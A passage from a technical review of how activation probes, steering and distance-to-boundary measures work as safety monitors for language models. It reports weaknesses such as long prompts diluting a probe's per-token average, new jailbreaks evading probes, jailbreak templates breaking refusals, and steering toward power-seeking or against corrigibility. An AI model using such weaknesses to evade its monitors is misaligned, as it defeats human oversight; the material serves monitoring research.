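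Physical danger is a harder test because an instruction, such as one to microwave an egg, can be harmless as text but dangerous when a robot carries it out. In *When Words Are Safe but Actions Kill*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained probes on household instructions in four Qwen models. Probes trained only on openly harmful wording caught 20–33% of the physical hazards. They raised no false alarms, so a lower threshold might have caught more. PRISM, a probe trained on both kinds of danger, caught 79–82% of the physical hazards, with false-alarm rates of 12–14%.

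A classifier that used only word frequencies also caught 70% of those hazards, so a second dataset was built in which words alone were no help. In this dataset, whether an instruction was dangerous depended on the combination of an object and a place. On a random split, word frequencies gave an AUROC of 0.497 and PRISM gave 0.905. But a probe trained on labels unrelated to physics reached 0.735 by memorising combinations.

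PRISM's AUROC was 0.718 on combinations absent from its training data, while the probe with arbitrary labels fell to 0.398. (The dataset's balancing pushes uninformative methods below 0.5 on this test.) PRISM therefore learned something about physical danger that carries over to new combinations, but the random split had greatly exaggerated how much.

### Probes in deployed products

Google has put activation probes into its Gemini products to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, tested several designs on attacks that differed from the training data in known ways. Training included short attacks and multi-turn conversations, but no long prompts or jailbreaks. The table shows the share of attacks missed by a simple linear probe, which averages its scores over all tokens, and by the design they selected:

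| Type of attack | Simple linear probe | Selected probe |
|---|---|---|
| Short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Multi-turn conversations | 63.3% | 26.3% |
| Long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Existing jailbreaks | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| New jailbreaks written by Gemini | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The long prompts surround a harmful request with whole code repositories, which lowers the average score per token. Suppose 50 tokens of a request score 10 each and every other token scores −1. In a prompt of 100 tokens the average is 4.5, well on the harmful side. In a prompt of 1,000 tokens it is −0.45, and a probe that averages over all tokens classifies the same request as harmless. The selected probe avoids this by averaging over windows of ten tokens and using the highest result. SIREN also averages over all tokens, so it could have the same weakness on very long inputs.

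A better design fixed the failures on long prompts and helped greatly with existing jailbreaks, but it barely helped with new ones. Designs that handled one kind of shift very well often handled another badly. One design caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of long harmless prompts. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad generalisation requires both a suitable design and diverse training data.

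Reflection AI, another developer, relied on a large, detailed dataset. Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, trained a probe for the company's Beam model on more than a million labelled segments of AI agents' work. They set the probe's threshold to flag at most 5% of harmless sessions in a validation set. In held-out sessions, the probe caught 93.1% of harmful segments, while a separate language model reading the text caught 72.7%.

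They also replayed recorded attacks from the security company Gray Swan. The estimated success rate fell from 8.27% to 0.56%, counting an attack as stopped if the alarm came by the end of the response. But Gray Swan also supplied some of the material behind the training scenarios, and the recorded attacks were fixed in advance. Attackers who adapt to the probe would be a harder test.

A probe trained on a narrow range of examples may have no advantage over simpler signals, and even wide training doesn't guarantee one. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) tested whether probes trained under ordinary conditions could detect incorrect tool use by AI agents. Under adversarial conditions, the probes did not consistently beat simple measures of the model's uncertainty. In one model, all of the simple measures did better than the probes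 under an attack meant to override the system's instructions.

### When to trust a margin

A margin is most trustworthy when the training data included both harmful and harmless examples similar to the new prompt. The best evidence that a margin can be trusted is a test on held-out sources, at the threshold the operator will use, with harmless prompts that share the form and vocabulary of harmful ones. Even then, a typo or a different last token can change the classification of a prompt with a small margin.

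The largest margins can have the least support from training examples, because a linear probe's confidence grows with distance from its boundary, even in regions where it has no examples. The toy probe from earlier, with w = (1, 1, 0) and b = −4, put its harmless training examples at a margin of −1.41. It gives an activation at (−10, −10, 0) a margin of −17 and a probability of being harmful below one in ten billion. The four training examples can't justify that confidence, because none of them is near the new point.

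The probe can also miss a large difference. An activation at (0, 0, 50) has a margin of −2.83, twice as far into the safe side as the harmless examples. No training example had a third number above 1, but the probe gives that number no weight, so changing it to 0 or 5,000 would leave the margin the same. Doda found something similar in real models. For the average difference between missed jailbreaks and harmless training prompts, 96–98% of the squared length lay in directions that had no effect on the probes' output.

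An operator can detect unfamiliar inputs by measuring how far an activation lies from the training data, for instance with the Mahalanobis distance. Unfamiliar inputs are often harmless, so a large distance from the training data is better treated as a reason to distrust the margin than as a sign of danger. The operator can then send the prompt to a slower, more capable check.

Google's researchers tested a two-stage system that sends a prompt to a language model when the probe's score is in the middle of its range. With the language model handling about 8% of prompts, the system made fewer errors than either the probe or the language model alone. But because the system uses only the score to decide which prompts to send, an unfamiliar attack with a large margin on the safe side would never reach the language model.

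## How much a step in activation space changes behaviour

A boundary can classify new inputs correctly even if it has little to do with what the model does next. Premise 3 is that moving an activation toward the boundary brings the model's behaviour closer to failing. This requires the direction that tracks a property to influence behaviour too, and behaviour to change in some orderly way with distance. Few of the relevant experiments measure harmful compliance, and most measure behaviours that are easier to score, such as answering true or false or writing in a particular language.

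### Tracking a property and producing it

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements and told it to judge them incorrectly. A probe that projected layer 20 activations onto a "truth direction" separated true statements from false ones with an AUROC of 0.98.

To find out which parts of that direction matter, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few features drawn from a large set, in this case 16,384:

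h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and fᵢ is how strongly it is active. The probe's projection splits up in the same way:

w · h ≈ f₁(w · d₁) + f₂(w · d₂) + …

A feature can align closely with the probe but contribute little because it is barely active. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 contributes 0.09, while one with an alignment of 0.3 and an activation of 4 contributes 1.2.

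Tiwari and colleagues chose 16 features by several methods, removed them, and counted how often the model's answer flipped between "True" and "False":

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Shift in the probe's projection |
|---|---|---|
| Most closely aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 16% |
| Contributing most to the probe, counting activation | 17.6% | 40% |
| Aligned with the probe and influential on the answer | 12.1% | 5% |
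| Most influential on the answer, ignoring the probe | 5.4% | 6% |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.2% |

"Influential" features are those where a small change in activation most affected the gap between the model's scores for "True" and "False".

Despite the paper's title, the truth direction influences the answer. Removing all of it flipped 18.1% of answers, barely more than removing the 16 features in the second row. But the shift in the probe's projection is a poor guide to how many answers flip. Removing the closely aligned features shifted the projection about three times as much as removing the features in the third row, but flipped half as many answers. The size of the change to the activation doesn't explain this, since the closely aligned features made up 13.9% of the activation's length and the third-row features only 5.7%.

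These results come from one model and one layer, and they are weak evidence about honesty. In one test of the third-row features, 86 of the 90 flips went from "True" to "False" and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%, so these features seem to promote the answer "True" whether or not it is correct.

Information can also be readable in one place and influential in another. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count black shapes. The model splits an image into patches, treats each patch as a token, and predicts the count from an extra token, called CLS, that collects information from the patches. To test whether a token's activation influenced the prediction, they copied it from one image to the same position in another and checked whether the predicted count changed.

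In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the total count from the patches containing shapes. Yet copying one of these patches from an image with two shapes to an image with one changed the prediction from 1 to 2, even though the patch contained the same shape in both images. In the final layers, probes recovered the count from these patches with over 90% accuracy, but copying them had no effect. Probes also recovered the count from the CLS token with about 90% accuracy by the middle layers, but copying the token changed the prediction only in the final layers.

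Huang and Chang suggest that the middle layers are still moving information from the patches into the CLS token. Anything copied into that token too early gets mixed with later additions, and the patches stop mattering once the transfer is over. The model and images were very simple, but the same timing problem could affect a safety monitor. A probe may work best at a layer where the model has already finished using the information.

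The most direct test of whether a larger projection means more of a behaviour draws on economics. People tend to take different risks after a paper loss than after one they have settled. Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this distinction in Gemma 3 4B. They estimated a direction from 756 pairs of prompts, and it also separated settled from unsettled outcomes on new prompts.

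When the projection was one standard deviation higher, the model bet about 84 Swiss francs more. After controls for the prompts' topic, amount and other features, the difference fell to 5 francs and was no longer significant. Within matched pairs, the difference in projection had almost no correlation with the difference in bets (0.072) or in risk ratings (0.001). When the model was steered, the median change in bets and risk ratings was zero at every strength tested, and the average bet rose slightly whether the steering went forwards or backwards.

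The model may not use the distinction when it chooses a bet, since it didn't reproduce the human pattern without steering either. The result is a useful warning that a safety probe's direction can represent its property accurately, generalise to new prompts and still have no bearing on the behaviour someone hopes to predict.

### A direction that does both

Steps of the same length can have very different effects on behaviour, depending on their direction. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) looked for the direction that best separated pairs of languages at each layer of seven models, with about 1 to 27 billion parameters. Adding it changed the output language in all seven. In Qwen 3.5-2B, a step in this direction raised the share of Chinese characters in the output from almost nothing to 99.4%, while a random step of the same length raised it to 2.7%. When steering away from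 Chinese, the language step left 0.1% Chinese characters and the random step left 86.6%.

Even here, the effect depended on the layer. When the model was writing Chinese, removing the language component in the early and middle layers had almost no effect, but removing it at the last layer cut the share of Chinese characters from 89% to 18%. The most effective layers for steering also varied with the model, the pair of languages and which of the two languages the model was steered towards.

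The refusal direction also passes this kind of test in many models. A direction that tracks a property therefore sometimes produces the behaviour, but researchers can only find out whether it does by intervening on it. If it does, they then need to establish how much behaviour changes per unit of distance.

### Sensitivity to small steps

For a very small step δ, calculus gives a simple answer:

change in output ≈ J δ

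J is the Jacobian, a table of rates of change. The entry in row i and column j is how fast output number i changes as activation number j increases. Suppose there are two of each, and

J = [8, 0; 0, 0.1]

where the semicolon separates the rows. A step of 0.1 along the first coordinate changes the output by 0.8, while a step of 0.1 along the second changes it by 0.01. The two steps have the same length, but one has 80 times the effect. In the earlier example where later layers used only one of the two coordinates, the column for the unused coordinate would be all zeros.

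In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) rotated early activations toward many different directions and measured how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. The most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive ones. Ordinary distance gives all these directions equal weight. A probe's margin weights them by how well they separate the training labels, which need not match how much a small step along them changes the model's output.

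The Jacobian also changes from one activation to another. Over a longer step, the exact change is the sum of many tiny ones, each with its own Jacobian:

change in output = ∫₀¹ J(h + tδ) δ dt

If J stays about the same along the way, doubling the distance doubles the change, and measuring J once at the start is enough to predict it. In trained language models, J often changes a lot.

### Flat stretches and sudden jumps

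The evidence comes from moving step by step between the activations of two real prompts. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) found in an early report, *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, that small changes hardly affected GPT-2's output over some stretches, which they called plateaus. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) then tested the idea across models in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* and introduced the term "stable regions" for parts of activation space where small changes barely affect the output.

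They took the final-token activations A and B of two prompts after the first layer, and replaced A with a point part of the way to B:

h(α) = A + α(B − A)

At α = 0 this is A, at α = 1 it is B, and at α = 0.5 it is halfway between them. They ran the remaining layers from each of 50 such points and measured how far the final activation had moved:

d(α) = ‖F(A) − F(h(α))‖

F stands for the rest of the model, running on the first prompt. If the output changed in proportion to distance, d(α) would rise in a straight line.

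Across 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts from English books, the model's output typically changed little near either prompt's activation and steeply somewhere between them. Among OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, this rise was sharper in larger models. In OLMo models with random weights, the output changed at a nearly constant rate along the path, and the rise became sharper as training went on, so the models learn these flat regions during training.

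Very similar prompts gave nearly straight lines in the smallest Qwen2 model. One such pair differed only in whether a dusty book gave off a cloud of "mist" or "dust". Janiak and colleagues take this to mean that both prompts lie in the same region. Because they divided each curve by its total change, a straight line can represent a small overall change. The contrast between similar and unrelated prompts was weaker in the larger Qwen2 models.

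Janiak and colleagues saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma. Gemma now looks like less of an exception, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B and five other models. They rotated activations instead of moving them in a straight line, which may partly explain why their Gemma result differs.

In *Activation plateaus: Where and how they emerge*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the plateaus in GPT-2 Large to the MLPs. When they held the MLPs' outputs constant along the path, the plateaus disappeared, while doing the same to attention had little effect. Each layer further flattened the plateaus and steepened the jump between them, so the pattern was strongest when many layers separated the change from the measurement. The size of the MLPs' Jacobians also spiked at the jump.

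Monitors often use activations from the middle or later layers, where fewer layers remain to create a plateau. Janiak and colleagues still saw a jump in Qwen2-1.5B when they started from layer 7 instead of layer 1, but it was smoother. They also measured only the final activation at one token, which determines the next token. A whole answer can change more gradually than its next token, or it can depend on a single token.

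### What the slope misses

A toy output with one input shows why the Jacobian can't predict a jump:

f(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(x − 1)))

The output stays near 0 until x gets close to 1, then climbs quickly to nearly 1. Moving from x = 0 to x = 0.4 raises it by 0.002, while a step of the same length from 0.8 to 1.2 raises it by 0.76, over 300 times as much.

Suppose the model fails when f reaches 0.5, which happens at x = 1. The slope at x = 0 is only 0.00045, so extending it in a straight line puts the failure about 1,100 units away, when the true distance is 1. The formula for estimating flip distance from the gap between two scores can go wrong in the same way. In the three unrelated pairs where Janiak and colleagues tracked the gap between the scores of two next words, that gap jumped much as d(α) did.

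A flat slope is therefore weak evidence of safety. It shows that very small changes do little, but the edge of the plateau could be close or far away. At the jump, the slope overestimates the effect of a larger step. The slope at x = 1 is 2.5, which gives an estimated rise of 2.5 for one more unit, but the output can rise by only another 0.5.

The direction of the step affects where a plateau ends, but how it does so is less settled. In the 2024 report on GPT-2, steps toward other real activations changed the output more than random steps did, but Heimersheim later became less confident in that comparison because of problems with the baseline. The 2026 study used a stricter test, comparing directions for concepts such as wealth and gender with even mixtures of two such directions, and using differences between randomly paired activations as a control.

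Steps along concept directions left the plateau at slightly shorter distances than steps along mixtures of them, but control directions showed no such difference. In the formula Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim fitted, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to go 2^(1/2 − 1/p) times as far as either one alone. The factor is 1 when p = 2, which corresponds to ordinary distance. The median p for concept directions in Gemma was 2.3, so the mixture has to go about 5% further. The effect appeared in all six models, but it is much smaller than the 70-fold differences between single directions.

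### Moving from one basin to another

If trained models divide activation space into regions, steering might work by moving an activation from one region into the next. *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) tested this in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The researchers moved activations around circles, which keeps their length constant, and measured where the following layers squeezed neighbouring points together or spread them apart. They call the squeezed areas basins.

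Two activations from real text usually lay in separate basins, with a strongly stretched barrier between them. Two artificial activations with the same averages and spreads as the real ones usually shared a basin. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC of at least 0.94 in every model.

The researchers examined the refusal direction in Llama 3 8B Instruct while the model answered "Why is the sky blue?" and refused a request about poisoning someone. The answer's tokens lay in one basin and the refusal's in another. When the researchers moved only the first token of the sky answer into the refusal basin, the model refused the question, and most of the later tokens fell in the refusal basin without further steering. Two requests are only an illustration, but this is the closest these experiments come to the failures that safety monitors are meant to catch.

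A larger experiment with languages tested whether the basins matter. If they do, steering should work best when each activation moves just far enough to reach the middle of the target basin, instead of every activation moving the same distance. On 10,000 tokens of English web text, Finlayson and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B toward Chinese and checked the most probable next token:

| How far each activation moved | Chinese next token | Non-Chinese next token |
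|---|---|---|
| The average difference between the languages | 58.6% | 18.7% |
| One distance, tuned on other text | 74.8% | 8.2% |
| To the middle of the target basin | 77.9% | 6.6% |
| The best distance for each token, found by trying them | 82.4% | 3.9% |

The remaining tokens, such as punctuation, could belong to either language. Aiming for the basin beat the tuned distance without any tuning, which supports the idea that basins affect behaviour. But tuning alone accounted for most of the improvement over the first row, and on text like the tuning data the basin method led by only about one percentage point. One distance for all activations is a fair approximation in this task if someone has measured which distance works.

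### Too weak, too strong, and recovery

Whole answers also change unevenly as steering strength increases. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered Qwen3.5-27B toward harmful behaviour on 313 test prompts. At strength 1, every response was coherent and only one was harmful. At strength 3, 20% of responses were coherent, and at strength 5, 1.3% were.

*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports a similar trade-off for personality traits. The trait became more pronounced at low to moderate steering strengths and then faded, while coherence fell throughout. A few formatting and style traits kept improving with stronger steering. In Srivastav's tests on 200 simple science questions, moderate steering made Qwen reason in Chinese 98% of the time and reduced its accuracy from 92% to 80.5%. Strong steering produced Chinese every time but no valid answers.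 *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) notes that people mostly choose the strength by trial and error, and offers a theory of how steering strength changes next-token probabilities.

So safety risk need not keep rising as an activation moves further past the boundary. Harmful compliance requires a usable answer, and a model pushed very far produces gibberish. A probe would give these extreme activations its highest scores, even though moderate ones could be more dangerous.

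A model can also return to its original behaviour while the steering is still on. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday topics while steering them toward unrelated ones. They set the steering strength so that the first attempt scored about 30 out of 100. In one case, Llama-3.3-70B answered a question about probability by describing body positions, wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and made a second attempt, which scored 75.

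Llama-3.3-70B restarted and improved in this way in 3.8% of responses, and the four smaller models did so in under 1%. Without steering, there were no restarts in 7,892 responses. Recovery was most common when the steering was slightly weaker than the chosen strength. Prompting the model to stop if it went off topic raised the rate to 14.8%.

The off-topic text seems to trigger much of this self-correction. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an answer that had already gone off topic, it restarted 7–13.5% of the time. But the new text only partly explained why the steered model stayed on topic after restarting, while the steering was still active. They also found 26 features associated with self-correction, and switching them off reduced restarts by a quarter.

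They counted only restarts that the model put into words, so they would have missed any recoveries it didn't mention, and going off topic isn't a safety failure. But steering displaced the activations by the same amount before and after each recovery, so the size of the displacement was not enough to determine what the model would write over a long answer.

### Curved paths

All the distances so far are measured in a straight line, which may not be the natural route between two activations. For example, several models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If the circle has radius 1, Monday and Thursday are 1.95 apart in a straight line, but that line passes within about 0.22 of the centre, where no day lies. The route around the circle through Tuesday and Wednesday is longer, at 2.69, but stays among points that represent days.

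*Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares these two routes on questions such as what day comes four days after Monday. The model's probability moved steadily from one day to the next along the curve, but jumped between days that weren't neighbours along the straight line.

It is less clear how often curves help with safety-related behaviours. *Curveball Steering* (Raval, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested a curved method on two small models. The method maps activations into a space where a curve becomes a straight line, takes a step there, and maps the result back. For the four behaviours below, the paper reports the largest increase in the probability of choosing the answer matching the behaviour. "Corrigibility" here means accepting correction by humans.

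| Behaviour | Llama-3.2-1B, straight | Llama-3.2-1B, curved | Phi-3.5-mini, straight | Phi-3.5-mini, curved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power-seeking | 16% | 47% | 2.9% | 14.9% |
| Wealth-seeking | 15% | 28% | 2.3% | 6.7% |
| Self-awareness | 14% | 24% | 0.6% | 25.4% |
| Corrigibility | 21% | 17% | 2.1% | 93.4% |

The curved method did better in seven of these eight comparisons, but it did much worse on some personality traits, and the better method for the same trait could differ between models. In Llama, straight steering raised rudeness scores by 85.7 points out of 100 and curved steering by only 26.1. In Phi, the curved method did better, by 100 points to 61.

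Raval and colleagues also tried to measure the curvature directly. They trained a separate network to compress activations, then divided the shortest distance along the curved surface by the straight-line distance. They argue that this ratio would be close to 1 in a flat space, and they often found much larger values. But they measured the straight line in the compressed coordinates, whose scale is arbitrary, so a flat space that the network had rescaled could also give a ratio far from 1. The steering results are therefore better evidence of curvature than the ratios.

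### The size of a margin

Premise 3 holds in a limited form for some behaviours. Moving far enough along the language direction changes the language, and moving far enough along the refusal direction changes whether the model refuses. The stronger claim, that each unit of distance brings a change in behaviour closer by a similar amount, conflicts with most of these results. The evidence against it is strongest for next-token predictions after changes in early layers, and weaker for refusal.

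Suppose a refused request has a margin of 10 from a probe's boundary, and the model would switch to compliance at a margin of 2. One rewording reduces the margin from 10 to 3, and the model still refuses. A second reduces it from 3 to 1.5, and the model complies. An operator who saw only the margins would have been more alarmed by the first rewording because it moved the margin further, although only the second changed the model's behaviour. To interpret the margins correctly, the operator would need to know the margin at which this model switches for this kind of request.

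## How distance relates to the probability of failure

Premise 4 is that failure in use is more likely when activations are closer to the boundary. To turn a distance into a probability, we need to know how much activations vary in the direction of the boundary. A boundary 3 units away poses little risk if activations rarely move 1 unit toward it, but a serious risk if they often move 5.

### The reliability index

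Suppose a model's activations follow a normal distribution, a bell curve in every direction, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. Suppose also that the model fails whenever the projection onto some direction u of length 1 exceeds a threshold t, so the boundary is flat. The projections have mean μ · u and spread σ = √(uᵀΣu), which gives

β = (t − μ · u) / σ

P(failure) = Φ(−β)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a normal variable with mean 0 and spread 1 falls below x. β is the distance from the mean to the boundary, counted in standard deviations. At a distance of 3, the probability of failure is 0.13% if the spread is 1 and 6.7% if the spread is 2, so the same distance can mean 50 times the risk. β also equals the smallest Mahalanobis distance from the mean to the boundary, so unlike plain distance it stays the same when someone rescales the activations.

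Structural engineers call β the reliability index, and Michael Hasofer and Niels Lind published the best-known version in 1974. Suppose a beam's strength averages 100 with a standard deviation of 8, and the load on it averages 70 with a standard deviation of 6. If the two are independent and normally distributed, strength exceeds load by an average of 30, with a standard deviation of √(64 + 36) = 10. The index is 30/10 = 3, which corresponds to a 0.13% chance that the beam fails.

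This calculation is legitimate in engineering partly because failure has a physical definition, which is that load exceeds strength. Engineers can measure how strengths and loads vary, usually with a modest number of variables, and can transform non-normal variables into normal ones. If the boundary curves, they can check the answer by simulation. Loads such as wind and snow also aren't chosen to exploit a building's weakest point. A safety researcher would need equivalent conditions for a language model, including a boundary where the model's behaviour changes, which may not be where a probe's label changes.

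The index describes a whole population of inputs. To apply it to one refused prompt, we could replace the mean with that prompt's activation, and the population's spread with the spread of the changes that rewording or further conversation would cause. Two prompts with the same margin would then have different risks if rewording moved one's activation further than the other's. The formula can't account for random sampling of the answer, because the activation at the end of the prompt is the same in every run.

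The probability of failure is also very sensitive to β when failures are rare. A β of 4.75 corresponds to one failure in a million, and a β of 4 to about one in 32,000.

### Why failures are close in high dimensions

In a space with thousands of dimensions, even very rare failures can lie close to most activations, so a short distance to failure does not necessarily mean that a model is unusually fragile.

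Suppose activations have 4,096 independent, normally distributed coordinates, each with a spread of 1. A typical activation is then √4,096 = 64 from the centre. If failures have total probability p, and p is below one half, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

median distance to the nearest failure ≤ −Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For p = one in a million, the limit is 4.75. At least half of all activations therefore lie within 4.75 standard deviations of a failure, whatever shape the failure region has. A flat boundary is the best case, because it keeps the failures as far from the other points as possible. The inequality also has a version for other shares of the points, by which at least 95% lie within 6.4. Making failures a thousand times rarer, at one in a billion, raises the limit for the median only from 4.75 to 6.0.

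A random push moves only about 1/64 as far toward a flat boundary as a direct push of the same length, so it would need a length of about 304 to cover the same distance of 4.75. We should therefore expect targeted pushes to have a much larger effect than random ones of the same size, even in a model that rarely fails.

The best evidence that these formulas describe real networks comes from image classifiers. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added normal noise with spread σ to every number in an image. If a classifier with a flat boundary gets a share p of the noisy copies wrong, its nearest error lies at a distance of

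d = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the predicted distance from an image to the nearest error is 0.23. Noisy copies of a small colour image of 3,072 numbers are about 5.54 away from it, over 20 times as far. For each test image, Ford and colleagues found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then searched for the nearest error. Most results were close to the formula's prediction, so a strangely shaped boundary wasn't needed to explain errors very near an image.

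There were exceptions. The formula predicted that the classifier would mistake a photograph of a panda for a poodle at a distance of 0.246, and the search found such an error at 0.189. But a search for any error found one at 0.024, where the classifier labelled the panda a lemur. Training a model that recognised handwritten digits to withstand small deliberate changes made it harder to fool with such changes, but less accurate on noisy digits than an ordinary model (78.2% against 96.9%). *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) makes the theoretical link between distance and the probability of failure for idealised data, but cautions that real data may be more complicated.

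Under the same normal distribution, the inequality guarantees that if the median distance to failure is 4.75, the probability of failure is at most one in a million. But a short distance doesn't guarantee that failures are common. For example, if a model fails whenever the first coordinate is within a billionth of a whole number, every activation is at most half a unit from failing, but only about two in a billion fail.

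### Assumptions that fail for language models

Extreme values are more common in language models' activations than they would be in a normal distribution. *Estimating Rare Events in Language models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) estimated the probability of rare outputs using either a normal distribution or a Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has heavier tails. The loss, a measure of error, was typically about five times as high with the normal distribution.

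Heavy tails matter most for the rarest failures. A Student-t distribution with five degrees of freedom, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1, puts 0.08% of cases beyond 4.75. That is over 800 times the share for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation.

A curved boundary can make the formula completely wrong. Suppose a model fails whenever an activation is more than 60 standard deviations from the mean in any direction. The formula gives a failure probability of practically zero, because the nearest failure is 60 standard deviations away. But in 4,096 dimensions a typical activation is 64 from the mean, so nearly every activation fails. The formula also underestimates the probability, though less severely, when a model can fail in many ways. With 1,000 independent flat boundaries, each 4.75 from the mean, the combined probability is about 0.1%, compared with one in a million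 for a single boundary. Refusal seems to depend on more than one mechanism, so measuring the distance along one known direction could miss most of the risk.

The inputs can also change after testing. If a new group of users shifts the mean activation two standard deviations toward a boundary that was 4.75 standard deviations away, the probability of failure rises roughly 3,000-fold, from one in a million to about 0.3%.

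Attackers are a harder problem because they try many prompts and keep the ones that work. Most of an attacker's prompts could therefore end up in a region that ordinary prompts almost never reach. Distance can also overstate the probability of failure. Parulekar and Liu acknowledge that an extreme activation may not correspond to any possible text, in which case neither users nor attackers could produce it.

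### Testing the normal curve on rare outputs

Wu and Hilton (2024) came close to testing the formula directly in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*. They fed random token sequences from eight sources, such as English words and Python code, to transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank one particular token as the most probable next token, an event that is harmless but easy to check. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs per source to find tokens for which the true probability of this event was between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method was then limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for most of these events to occur even once.

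Their simplest method measures the gap between the token's score and the highest score, fits a normal curve to it and estimates the chance that the gap closes. The table shows the average loss for each method, where lower is better and the loss depends on the ratio of the true probability to the estimate:

| Method | 1-layer model | 4-layer model |
|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 2.49 | 2.62 |
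| Normal curve fitted to the gap | 2.36 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.16 |
| Input search, treating tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.92 |
| Input search, allowing for interactions between tokens | 1.55 | 1.48 |

The normal curve's estimates were barely better than a single well-chosen guess applied to every token, even though Wu and Hilton had adjusted them using the true probabilities of other tokens. They adjusted the other methods' estimates in a similar way.

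The recombination method uses geometry more carefully. After rescaling the activations, it finds the shortest vector that makes the model produce the token, the counterpart of the nearest failure point in the reliability index. It then splits each activation into a part along that vector and a remainder. Pairing every part with every remainder turns 65,000 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. This works if the two parts are independent. As the number of samples grew, however, the method's loss levelled off at a worse value than that of the input searches, and Wu and Hilton attribute this to the independence assumption.

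Parulekar and Liu later found that this method overestimates probabilities, especially the smallest ones. Their own method moves activations toward the rare output in stages and multiplies the stages' probabilities together. It was less biased, but its errors varied more from token to token. Distances inside a model therefore contain some information about rare outputs. So far the evidence comes from models with at most four layers and single-token events.

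### Reading risk from the output probabilities

A model's own output probabilities provide another way to estimate how close a refusal came to failing, without choosing a layer or a measure of distance. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, define harmful reachability as

H = total probability of all continuations, up to a fixed length, that a judge labels harmful

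There are far too many possible continuations to check every one, so the search keeps at most the two most probable tokens at each step. Over eight tokens, this gives at most 256 continuations, which a language model then judges.

They tested four models on 100 harmful requests, first in plain form and then in 18 jailbreak templates. The jailbreak columns show the share of requests that at least one template broke, and the highest reachability across the templates:

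| Model | Harmful answers, plain | Reachability, plain | Requests broken, jailbreaks | Highest reachability, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.906 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0% | 0.004 | 100% | 0.907 |
| Mistral-7B | 0% | 0.211 | 100% | 0.782 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0% | 0.002 | 76.7% | 0.144 |

All four models looked perfectly safe on plain requests when they always chose the most probable token, but Mistral's reachability was about 100 times Llama's. Mistral was also much closer to failing than the Qwen models on plain requests but somewhat further from failing than they were under jailbreaks, so even a measure expressed as a probability doesn't give a model one level of risk for all inputs.

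Kapoor and colleagues tested whether reachability predicts real failures by combining 30 requests with the 18 templates and sampling 100 answers to each of the 540 prompts. They used a different model to judge whether the answers were harmful. The rank correlation between reachability and the share of harmful answers ranged from 0.53 in Llama to 0.73 in the larger Qwen model, and the linear correlation ranged from 0.59 to 0.83. Picking the template with the highest reachability for each request produced 2.6 to 7.4 times as many harmful answers as picking one at random.

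These are good results for a graded measure of risk, though eight tokens cover little more than the opening of an answer. An automated search for jailbreaks against DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, guided by reachability, found a successful prompt in 73.3% of runs. When reachability also chose which prompt to submit, that prompt worked in only 31.7% of runs. A model can be likely to start complying and still not give a fully harmful answer.

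Estimating the probability of a complete harmful answer takes more work. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which draws answers from a version of the model steered toward harmful output and then corrects for the steering:

estimate = average of (probability under the original model / probability under the steered model), counting harmless answers as zero

If half of the steered answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to write each of them, the estimated probability of a harmful answer is 0.5/5,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. It uses a refusal direction to find failures efficiently, but it calculates the risk from output probabilities, not distance. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids using a second model by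 shifting sampling effort toward partial answers that look more likely to become harmful.

Angell and colleagues also found that ordinary rewordings of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one wording may therefore be a poor guide to the risk when users phrase the request differently. Estimates across a set of requests were more useful, and predicted both average and worst-case harm on new requests.

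### Forecasting from a small test

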